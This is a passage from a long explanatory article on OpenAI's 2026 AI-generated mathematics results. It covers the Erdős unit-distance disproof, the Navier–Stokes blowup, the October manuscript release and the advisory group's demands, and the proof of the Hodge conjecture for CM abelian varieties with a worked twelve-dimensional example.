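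Outside abelian varieties, the conjecture was known only in scattered cases. In 1978, Alberto Conte and Jacob Murre proved it for fourfolds covered by rational curves, which include those defined by a single cubic equation. Most fourfolds are not covered by rational curves, and for these the conjecture was generally open whenever a Hodge class with p = 2 did not come from divisors.

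## OpenAI's mathematics from May to September 2026

The Hodge result appeared less than five months after an OpenAI model first solved a famous open problem. OpenAI published several more results in between. Ten results in August cost about $2,000 in computing, while one in September cost several million dollars.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most of its points have four neighbours at distance 1.

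Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. For example, 1105 is a sum of two squares in several ways, including 33² + 4² and 32² + 9², so a grid point far from the edge has 32 other grid points at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 gives about 16n pairs at distance 1. With larger numbers in place of 1105 as n grows, the count reaches n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. This exponent falls slowly towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement also approaches 1.

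On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this. For infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gives no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. The gain is small at first (n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10^100), but the new construction eventually overtakes Erdős's, and the ratio between them grows without limit.

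The construction extends the idea behind 1105, which is 5 × 13 × 17. Each of these primes splits into two factors of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives eight different numbers of the same length, and multiplying those by 1, i, −1 and −i gives the 32 neighbours. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce many more differences of equal length. Number theorists already had the tools to show that suitable systems exist, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

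The model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI ran it on a collection of Erdős's problems to test whether it could contribute to research. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the input as "a straightforward query". OpenAI did not say what the solution cost.

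OpenAI sent this proof to outside mathematicians, who checked it by reading it. Nine of them wrote a companion paper with a streamlined version of the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes one of the nine, Timothy Gowers, as saying that a human-written version would have merited immediate acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Within weeks, four mathematicians understood the proof well enough to disprove another conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers, using related techniques.

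### The ten results of August

Before its next large release, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was then making public, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. This conjecture from the 1970s concerns networks of points joined by edges, in which no single edge is the only link between two parts of the network. According to the conjecture, one can choose loops in any such network so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops.

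OpenAI published the prompt for this proof. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents (copies of the model working in parallel), not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. The proof was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried.

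On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra, in a manuscript of 249 pages:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill space in high dimensions |
| Error-correcting codes | Exponentially smaller upper bounds on the size of a code whose words must differ by a given amount |
| Sofic groups | A group that finite permutations cannot approximate, the first known |
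| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: infinitely many different groups of the relevant kind have the same von Neumann algebra |
| Arithmetic circuits | Any formula for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least on the order of n⁴/log n inputs |
| Quantum games | If two players who share entangled particles cannot always win a game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially |
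| Lattices | Finding the closest lattice point is hard even if an answer may be too far away by a factor of n^(1/400) |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | True: a convex body in n dimensions whose centroid is its only interior lattice point has volume at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! |
| Ramsey numbers | With k colours, the number of points that forces a triangle of one colour grows roughly like a power of k^k |
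| Extremal graph theory | Two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns are false |

None of these is in algebraic geometry. Three are Erdős problems, one in the row on Ramsey numbers and two in the last row.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000 at Sol's public price. OpenAI's wording gives this as a total, though the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took it to be the cost per problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. If there were many, the whole effort cost much more than the ten successes. The figure also leaves out the training of the model and the work of OpenAI's staff, who used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

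The model then formalized each argument in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) examined the files and found no missing proofs and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The files also identify twelve main theorems, so readers can see exactly what the computer checked by starting with those statements instead of 249 pages. This was a large change from May, when nine experts provided the assurance.

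The August release drew criticism over the history of its results, which a Lean check does not cover. OpenAI's first announcement said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but presented it as new. The key step for non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed the announcement, and the revised text, which Human Progress reproduced, says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" an open problem. Five weeks later OpenAI used similar words about one of the Clay problems.

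### The Navier–Stokes equations

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the fluid. The viscosity term smooths out differences in speed. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can still break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time.

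On 8 September OpenAI announced that a fluid's speed can become infinite while its total energy stays finite. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks and speeds up until the speed becomes infinite.

It is easy to write down a flow that breaks down if the force f is unrestricted. One can substitute any such flow into the equation and set f equal to whatever is left over, but f then usually becomes infinite too. For f to stay smooth, the other terms must grow without bound and still cancel almost perfectly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the frictionless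 Euler equations, but the force was irregular and still had to be made smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two prize problems had been solved. In response, they set a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on every open prize problem, including the Hodge conjecture, and on some other problems. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. They worked in groups and could exchange messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

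Nearly 100 agents first settled the corresponding question for the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The winning group had received this kind of help. So the agents found the proof, but OpenAI's staff chose where to concentrate the effort and what information to share. (Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on closely related problems, disputed OpenAI's account of how the result came about.)

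OpenAI's page confirms two of the three figures most often repeated in press reports. The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started, and the winning group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The 88 hours include the early period when the agents were spread over many problems, but not the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra then took to formalize and check the proof in Lean. The page does not give the proof's length, which the press reported as 166 pages.

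It doesn't give a cost either. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives spoke of "millions of dollars", and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics team, told Quanta Magazine that the cost was several million. The token counts fit this. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems together, which Willison priced at $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens went into Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same rates. OpenAI's costs may have been quite different, since it doesn't pay public prices and the model was not Astra.

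### Why some saw a loophole

The Clay Institute's official description accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

- A: with no outside force, every suitable smooth starting flow in infinite space stays smooth forever.
- B: the same is true in a box that repeats in every direction.
- C: for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force in infinite space, no smooth solution lasts forever.
- D: the same is true in the repeating box.

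OpenAI proved C and D, which allow a force, unlike A and B, so all four could be true. The force is necessary in OpenAI's example because the fluid starts at rest and would never move without it.

Most experts state the problem without the force, since they had assumed that it didn't affect whether a flow can break down. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* therefore predicted that some mathematicians would call the solution a loophole or say that the real problem was still open. It added that the method may not extend to the equations without a force.

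This objection is about the result's importance, not its correctness. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled "that the problem was solved". The description's wording also rules out the easiest shortcut, an infinite force put in by hand. But most people in the field had in mind the question of whether a fluid can break down through its own motion alone, and that is still unanswered for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI did answer it for the Euler equations, with a solution that uses no force.

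OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. According to TVP World, the institute awards it only after publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians.

### What people said about the Hodge conjecture in September

Within days of the announcement, OpenAI told the New York Times that it had made substantial progress on a second prize problem during the previous five days. It did not name the problem, and said that it was considering how to publish the work responsibly. *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports both the statement and the rumour that the problem was the Hodge conjecture. Its text distinguishes the statement from the rumour, but its summary wrongly says that OpenAI had confirmed progress on the Hodge conjecture.

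On 17 September The Information published Palazzolo's report that OpenAI was close to solving another prize problem. Three days later the Russian technology site SecurityLab wrote that the report was based on one person familiar with OpenAI's work, who had said that employees expected a solution of the Hodge conjecture fairly soon. OpenAI was also discussing how to involve mathematicians in an announcement, to avoid another dispute like the one over Navier–Stokes. SecurityLab noted that no proof was public and that OpenAI had still not confirmed which problem it meant.

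Neither article repeats the rumour of a counterexample, and nothing OpenAI published supports it. The rumour was still a reasonable guess, because the model had settled Navier–Stokes by finding a flow that breaks down, and OpenAI's best-known result before that was a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

The manuscript of 6 October proves the Hodge conjecture only for CM abelian varieties. This fits OpenAI's statement to the New York Times, since "substantial progress" can describe a special case, and the company's revised August announcement had used the phrase for results that fell short of a solution. It does not match what The Information's source expected. Perhaps OpenAI's employees hoped to extend the special case to a full proof and could not, or perhaps the source mistook a special case for the whole conjecture, but no public evidence shows which.

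The statement to the New York Times may not have been about the Hodge conjecture. The October release also contained a major partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Leech and colleagues describe it as the first proof that a whole strip of the region the hypothesis concerns contains no zeros of the zeta function. The function's zeros govern the distribution of the primes.

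Most of the October results also came from a much cheaper kind of search. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof used about 13 million tokens for each of its 10,000 agents, so a typical October result took about as much computing as one of those agents. By OpenAI's own count, special cases made up 27% of the 372 problems in the release.

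## The release of 6 October 2026 and how its results were made

OpenAI began training the model behind the October results on 28 August, according to its 21 September announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The model's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof about eight days later. By 21 September the model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's mathematicians. The company gave no details of these solutions at the time. It released the 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

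### What the release contains

OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and track changes to them. It sorted them into 372 groups of related results, with an average of about two manuscripts per group. Some manuscripts rely on others, so a mistake in one can undermine several. For example, Leech and colleagues point out that a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem (here, whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other new results in the release.

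Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that each manuscript has its own citation details and that OpenAI keeps every earlier version public. The company warned that some results without Lean proofs could have problems, and promised to fix them quickly. By 8 October it had removed three manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% (about 100) as solved in special cases, which leaves about 37. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that every result either resolves a problem or makes substantial progress on it, so the remaining results are presumably progress of some other kind, such as a better bound on an unknown quantity.

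These percentages depend on the wording of each problem. The Hodge result is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, but it fully answers the narrower question of whether the conjecture holds for CM abelian varieties. Mathematicians had worked on that question in its own right since the 1960s. If it were listed as a separate problem, the manuscript would count as a full solution.

Leech and colleagues also count 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the 372. A counterexample needs only one object that breaks a rule, although finding it can be very hard, whereas a proof like the one for CM abelian varieties has to cover every member of an infinite family. OpenAI's two most famous earlier results, on unit distances and Navier–Stokes, were both constructions of something many people had expected not to exist. The October release is much broader evidence that the company's models can also prove general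 theorems.

### How the model produced a typical result

According to Constantin, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, meaning one copy of the model received a problem and worked on it without further instructions. The Navier–Stokes effort was far more elaborate, and even for the cycle double cover conjecture OpenAI had asked for a team of agents.

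"One prompt" may describe only the run that succeeded. OpenAI could have run the same prompt several times, or tried different wordings, and kept the run that worked. OpenAI did not state in its announcement of 6 October how many attempts it made at each problem, or whether the agent could run code or consult the mathematical literature, as the Navier–Stokes agents could.

In that announcement, OpenAI says an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. ChatGPT Pro is an expensive subscription that lets a user have a model work on one question at length. Because the figure measures computing, the internal model may have run for more or less than three hours. The figure is also hard to convert into money, which is why Leech and colleagues give a rough range of $100 to $1,000 per result.

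The three-hour average covers only results, and most attempts did not produce one. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed also took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. At Leech and colleagues' prices, each result would have cost between about $1,000 and $11,000, and the whole project between $400,000 and $4 million. On these assumptions, OpenAI would have spent no more on all 4,000 problems than it had on Navier–Stokes alone. Failed attempts may have used more than three hours, however, since a model that has not found a proof has no obvious point at which to stop.

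### What the success rate measures

The model produced publishable results on about 9% of the problems (372 of about 4,000) and fully solved about 6%. Both figures depend on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as a result, and fewer than half of the proofs behind them had a complete Lean check.

The 9% rate shows roughly how often a short, cheap run succeeded on the problems OpenAI chose. It would be more informative if outsiders knew how hard those problems were. A collection with many neglected questions would produce a higher rate than one of famous conjectures. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different selection of problems could easily account for the drop, even if the model had not become worse.

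Prominent problems do not seem to have lowered the success rate. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18% of the list, twice the overall rate, and the model's success rate on these problems was even higher if OpenAI did not give it all 500. Fame may be a poor guide to difficulty, or OpenAI may have tried the famous problems more often.

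With a larger effort, the model might solve some of the 3,600 or so problems it failed on, so 9% is not an upper limit on what it could do. Navier–Stokes took about 10,000 agents, and a single agent working for a few hours might well have failed on it. The 9% also can't be compared with a rate for human mathematicians, since nobody has given people the same 4,000 problems and a fixed amount of time.

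### The advisory group

OpenAI prepared the release with advice from outside mathematicians. It sought this advice after an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, warned that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the letter, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

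OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and invited others to join. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, who had helped check the unit-distance proof; the physicist Edward Witten; and François Charles, whose research is partly on Hodge classes.

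Martin Hairer, another of the nine, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members receive no pay and have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements. The institute provides legal and technical support. The group can only advise, and according to its website, each company remains responsible for its own decisions. OpenAI's statement that it drew on the group's advice therefore doesn't mean that the group approved the release.

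AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the release. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the custom that mathematicians understand the argument of any paper they publish, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. AI breaks this link between author and argument, because a person can now prompt a model and receive a proof they cannot follow.

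The group therefore recommended two procedures. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should publish much more information about how it obtained the result and pay for the work of understanding it. The announcement of 6 October names no mathematician who takes responsibility for any of the manuscripts, so the second procedure applies.

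### What the group asked for and what OpenAI supplied

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that it was important to continue |
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had the ideas, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements | Promised better exposition in future releases |
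| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with citation details and a record of changes, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Name the model | Called it an internal frontier model, the one that had solved Navier–Stokes |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
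| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for the same ten |
| Give the time taken and the estimated cost for each result | Gave average computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Published many Lean proofs and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems it had posed |
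| Fund work on human understanding, and let existing non-profit institutions distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI came closest to the recommendations on the format of the release. A reader can cite a particular version of a manuscript and see what changed later. GitHub still falls short of what AGMAI wanted for the scholarly record, because OpenAI controls the repository and could remove or rearrange it. Signal Desk reports that the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts had been formalized in Lean. The widely repeated figure of 42% is therefore a share of the manuscripts, not the share of the 372 problems with a complete Lean proof.

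The largest gap is in the information about individual results, since only ten of the 372, fewer than 3%, come with prompts and summaries. Leech and colleagues also object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces", because each one is a compressed account of the model's attempts. A complete record would include the failed approaches and changes of direction. It would help mathematicians see why a proof has the form it does, which is often hard to tell from a polished manuscript.

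OpenAI has not published the prompts for the other 362 results. A prompt can contain anything from the bare statement of a problem to a detailed plan for solving it. If an expert's prompt suggested the crucial idea, the expert deserves some of the credit, and the result is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. The single-prompt procedure limits how much people could have helped, but one prompt can still contain a lot of guidance.

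AGMAI's request about failures had a similar purpose. The total of 4,000 lets anyone calculate a success rate, but a geometer would learn more from a list. It would show whether OpenAI asked the model about Weil classes on all abelian sixfolds, or about the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties in general. If the model failed on these, those failures would suggest where the difficulty lies and where the methods behind the CM proof stop working. The announcement mentions statistics on the number of problems attempted but does not explain how OpenAI selected them.

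OpenAI's promise to improve its citations in future amounts to admitting that those in the October manuscripts fell short. The sphere-packing proof in the August release had already shown the risk of inadequate citation. AGMAI accepted that current models may not match a careful mathematician at tracing ideas to their sources, but it asked companies to do the best they could with those models before publication so that mathematicians would not have to do the work afterwards.

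OpenAI said it would fund events "around the understanding of major results produced by AI" and give details later, but it did not say how much it would spend or who would choose the topics. AGMAI had said that AI companies should not direct the work of understanding their results, and it wanted institutions with established procedures for awarding grants to decide which efforts to support. If OpenAI organizes a workshop on a few headline results, it will influence which proofs people study first, even if it has no say in what they conclude.

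### Why OpenAI kept testing the model

AGMAI's first and most basic request was that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, a practice it said "we do not endorse". Its detailed recommendations were for companies that ran such tests anyway. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's position.

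OpenAI said in its defence that it must keep testing its unreleased models on scientific problems to build better research tools sooner. This makes some sense, because a model may have seen the solutions to published problems during training, and a strong model may solve nearly all of them anyway. Open problems have neither drawback, and a Lean proof can settle whether the model succeeded.

But OpenAI could have measured its model's success rate fairly precisely with a few hundred problems instead of 4,000, and it could have invited mathematicians to choose them. Constantin reports that AGMAI also warned of a two-tier research system in which companies with private models outrun everyone else. A doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem cannot compete with a model that may solve it in an afternoon, and cannot use that model either.

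OpenAI plans to answer this part of the objection by giving scientists the model. It said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. Until then, mathematicians can read the proofs but cannot ask the model that wrote them to explain a step, fill a gap or try a related case. They can use other models for this, though these may be less capable.

AGMAI's first principle was that companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. Once the model had solved the problems, OpenAI could not keep the solutions private and still satisfy the group. Waiting to document every result fully would also have left some mathematicians working on problems that the company had already solved.

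### How OpenAI made the Hodge proof

Constantin reports that two of the October results, the Hodge proof for CM abelian varieties and the zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure. If that procedure was one prompt to one agent, OpenAI either obtained the Hodge proof in some other way or treated the manuscript differently afterwards.

The only difference Constantin mentions for the zeta result is that a person edited the write-up to make it more readable. Leech and colleagues infer that the result also took far more than three hours of computing, and both could be true. Constantin gives no explanation for the Hodge result. OpenAI may have used several agents, a longer run or a series of prompts, or someone may have edited the text.

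Some circumstantial evidence suggests a larger effort. Both exceptions concern Clay prize problems, and OpenAI had put agents on the Hodge conjecture before moving them to Navier–Stokes. It could have returned to the conjecture after finishing the Navier–Stokes proof. But TechSpot reports that the release contained advances related to three of the five remaining prize problems. Only two results were exceptions, so work on a prize problem did not always require special treatment.

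The published average puts a rough upper limit on the computing used for the Hodge proof, but only if it is a mean and includes the two exceptions. At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking in total. That is at most about 7 billion tokens, based on Leech and colleagues' estimate of 1 million to 20 million tokens per result. Even if nearly all of those tokens had gone into the Hodge proof, it would have used less than 6% of the roughly 130 billion that Navier–Stokes took.

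OpenAI's announcement does not give the prompt, the amount of computing used or a summary of the reasoning for the Hodge proof, and neither does Constantin's description of the repository. The prompt would be especially useful because it would show whether OpenAI asked for the CM case from the start or asked for the full conjecture and published the part that the model could prove. Knowing this would also help explain the September reports that a complete solution was near.

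It would also show how much the model had to discover. A prompt telling the model to combine André's reduction of the CM case with Markman's way of constructing cycles would have given it a considerable start. A model that can search the literature could also have found both papers by itself. The manuscript shows only part of this, since it includes the theorems the proof uses but not who thought of using them.

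## The special case and its proof

The theorem comes from a manuscript with the title *The rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties*. In plain terms, it is this:

> Let A be a complex abelian variety of CM type. For every p, each class in H^{2p}(A, Q) of type (p,p) is the class of an algebraic cycle with rational coefficients.

Broe and Jiang cite the manuscript under that title in November 2026, with no author listed, and describe the CM case as proved. Xie's survey gives the fullest description of the proof. That description began with an AI system's reading of the manuscript's source text, and a later review compared the theorem's statement and some of the supporting arguments with the original.

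The release contains other work on the conjecture. OpenAI grouped the CM manuscript with several others that use its theorem, but its proof does not rely on any of them. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), which matches OpenAI's manuscripts with papers by human mathematicians, also lists a manuscript called *Weil classes and Hodge classes on abelian powers*. OpenAI withdrew a related paper on eightfolds, but according to Xie, the CM manuscript does not cite it, so the withdrawal does not affect the proof.

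The Financial Times almost certainly meant the CM theorem when it referred to a special case. The other manuscripts in the group depend on this theorem, and it has consequences for number theory, Kim's field. In *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties*, Milne (2022) recalls that two earlier articles derived major conjectures about abelian varieties over finite fields from exactly this case.

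### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers all products and powers of CM abelian varieties, since these are also of CM type. The cycles may have rational coefficients with any denominators, so the theorem does not address the integer version of the conjecture. Xie also notes that the manuscript uses work by Hazama and Abdulali to treat the general Hodge conjecture, which is broader.

The theorem also settles the conjecture for some varieties that are not abelian. The Jacobian of the curve xᵐ + yᵐ = 1 is of CM type for every m. In 1979 Tetsuji Shioda and Toshiyuki Katsura showed how to build the higher-dimensional Fermat varieties x₀ᵐ + x₁ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ = 0 from products of such curves. The theorem therefore implies the Hodge conjecture for all these varieties, whereas earlier proofs needed conditions on m.

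For abelian varieties that are not of CM type, the conjecture remains open in general from dimension six up. CM members are dense in the families that Deligne used, and the CM theorem shows that the Hodge class comes from a cycle on each of them. If a single bound on the degrees and denominators of these cycles worked for all the CM members, the class would come from a cycle on every member of the family. The proof gives no obvious bound of this kind, so the cycles could become more and more complicated as the CM members approach a given member.

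### A new example in dimension twelve

Schoen's work had already settled the fourfold J × F, so a different variety is needed to show what is new. Let c be a root of x³ − 3x + 1 = 0. The three possible values of c are about 1.532, 0.347 and −1.879, so 3 + c is always positive. Let t be a square root of −(3 + c). Then

t⁶ + 9t⁴ + 24t² + 17 = 0,

and the six roots of this equation are approximately ±2.129i, ±1.830i and ±1.059i. Let K be the field of all combinations of powers of t with rational coefficients.

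To construct an abelian threefold on which K acts, choose one root from each pair. Evaluate every polynomial with integer coefficients at the three chosen roots, and treat the three results as the coordinates of a point in C³. These points form a lattice, and dividing C³ by it gives an abelian variety of CM type. Reversing all three signs gives the same lattice, so the eight choices produce four threefolds:

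| | ±2.129i | ±1.830i | ±1.059i |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | + | + | + |
| T₂ | + | − | − |
| T₃ | + | + | − |
| T₄ | + | − | + |

Counting each sign as 1 or −1, the rows for T₁ and T₂ add up to (2, 0, 0), and so do the rows for T₃ and T₄. This coincidence produces a Hodge class. Let T be the product T₁ × T₂ × T₃ × T₄, which has dimension 12. Write a₁, a₂, a₃ for the classes of type (1,0) given by the three coordinates of T₁, and write b, m and n in the same way for T₂, T₃ and T₄. Let t act on T₁ and T₂ as usual, and on T₃ and T₄ with the opposite sign. Exactly one letter from each threefold is then multiplied by 2.129i, and the product of these four letters is P₁. The other two columns give P₂ and P₃:

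- P₁ = a₁ b₁ m̄₁ n̄₁
- P₂ = a₂ b̄₂ m̄₂ n₂
- P₃ = a₃ b̄₃ m₃ n̄₃

Each product has two letters with a bar and two without, so its type is (2,2). The three products and their conjugates span a space that contains six independent rational classes, which are Hodge classes. They are Weil classes for the degree-6 field K rather than for a quadratic field. *Lecture 26 (May 1)*, notes from a Stony Brook University course, describes the general construction, which splits H¹ into one eigenspace for each embedding of the field in the complex numbers.

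None of these classes comes from divisors. The only symmetries of K are the identity and t → −t, so no two of the four threefolds are related by a nonconstant map. Every divisor class on T is therefore a sum of divisor classes from the factors, and the letters in a product of two divisor classes come in pairs, with both letters of each pair from the same threefold. But each of P₁, P₂ and P₃ contains one letter from each of the four threefolds.

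Markman's theorem does not apply directly to T because no imaginary quadratic field acts on it. K contains no such field because 3 + c has norm 17 and 17 splits into three different primes in the field generated by c. Li's proof for powers of CM fourfolds does not apply either, since it uses a quadratic field with two directions of each type to obtain the classes not generated by divisors. OpenAI's theorem implies that all six classes on T come from algebraic cycles of codimension 2.

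### Reducing every class to four factors

The proof first shows that it is enough to consider classes like those on T. Reversing the signs for T₃ and T₄ in the table gives every column two plus signs and two minus signs. André's reduction gives a similar table for any Hodge class on a CM abelian variety, with one row for each of 2p CM abelian varieties and equal numbers of plus and minus signs in every column.

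If the rows form opposite pairs, the class is easy to handle. Two opposite rows give a Hodge class of codimension 1, so the whole class is a product of divisor classes. The manuscript connects an arbitrary table to one of this kind through what Xie calls "two-row swaps". In a swap, two rows exchange their signs in some of the columns. The sums of the columns do not change, so every table along the way still represents a Hodge class. In this example with p = 3, two swaps are enough:

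| Row | Original table | After swapping column 2 of rows 4 and 6 | After swapping column 3 of rows 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | + + + + | + + + + |
| 2 | + − − + | + − − + | + − − + |
| 3 | + − + − | + − + − | + − + − |
| 4 | − + − − | − − − − | − − − − |
| 5 | − + − − | − + − − | − + + − |
| 6 | − − + + | − + + + | − + − + |

In the final table, rows 4, 5 and 6 are the opposites of rows 1, 2 and 3. The same procedure works for any table, since exchanging two signs at a time can produce any rearrangement of the signs in a column.

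Each swap replaces two rows v₃ and v₄ with two rows v₁ and v₂ that have the same sum:

v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄.

This is the relation among the four threefolds in T. If the corresponding class on a product of four abelian varieties always comes from a cycle, one can undo the swaps geometrically. One starts with the divisors for the final table and intersects them with the cycle for the last swap inside a larger product. One then intersects with enough ample divisors (multiples of which are hyperplane sections) to cut down the dimension, and projects away the two abelian varieties that are no longer needed. This gives a cycle for the table before that swap, and repeating the process leads back to the original class. Summing the images of the result under the Galois group then replaces coefficients in K with rational ones.

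None of this produces the cycle for the four-factor relation. Hazama had already shown that codimension 2 was enough, and the manuscript presents its reduction as only a small advance on the work of Hazama, André, Milne, and Ziyang Gao and Emmanuel Ullmo. Mathematicians lacked a source of cycles for the relation that worked for every field K.

### Looking for the cycle with a surface

OpenAI's proof gets these cycles from surfaces. Suppose that a smooth projective surface S has maps to T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄. Together they give a map from S to T, whose image is an algebraic cycle. Pull a₁ and b₁ back to S and multiply them to get a form ξ of type (2,0). Do the same with m₁ and n₁ to get another such form, ξ′. The integral

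∫_S ξ ∧ ξ̄′

is then the integral of P₁ over the image of S.

If this number is not zero, the class of the image has a nonzero part that pairs with P₁. The action of K on the four factors can isolate this part. The possible classes form a space of dimension 1 over K, so the action of K turns one nonzero class into all the others. The resulting cycles have dimension 2, but because they lie on an abelian variety, a theorem of David Lieberman lets one convert them into cycles of codimension 2. So for any four-factor relation, it is enough to find a surface with maps to the right abelian varieties and a nonzero integral.

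The manuscript looks for these surfaces among quotients of the ball in C², the set of pairs (z, w) with |z|² + |w|² < 1. One can construct such a quotient from K. Consider the Hermitian form

|x|² + |y|² − (c − 1)|z|²

on K³. For c ≈ 1.532 it has two positive directions and one negative direction, so its signature is (2,1), and for the other two values of c all its directions are positive. The lines on which the first version is negative correspond to the points of the ball. Matrices with integer entries in K that preserve the form act on these lines, and dividing the ball by a suitable group of them gives a smooth surface. Because the form is positive in every direction for the other values of c, the surface is compact, by a criterion of Armand Borel and Harish-Chandra.

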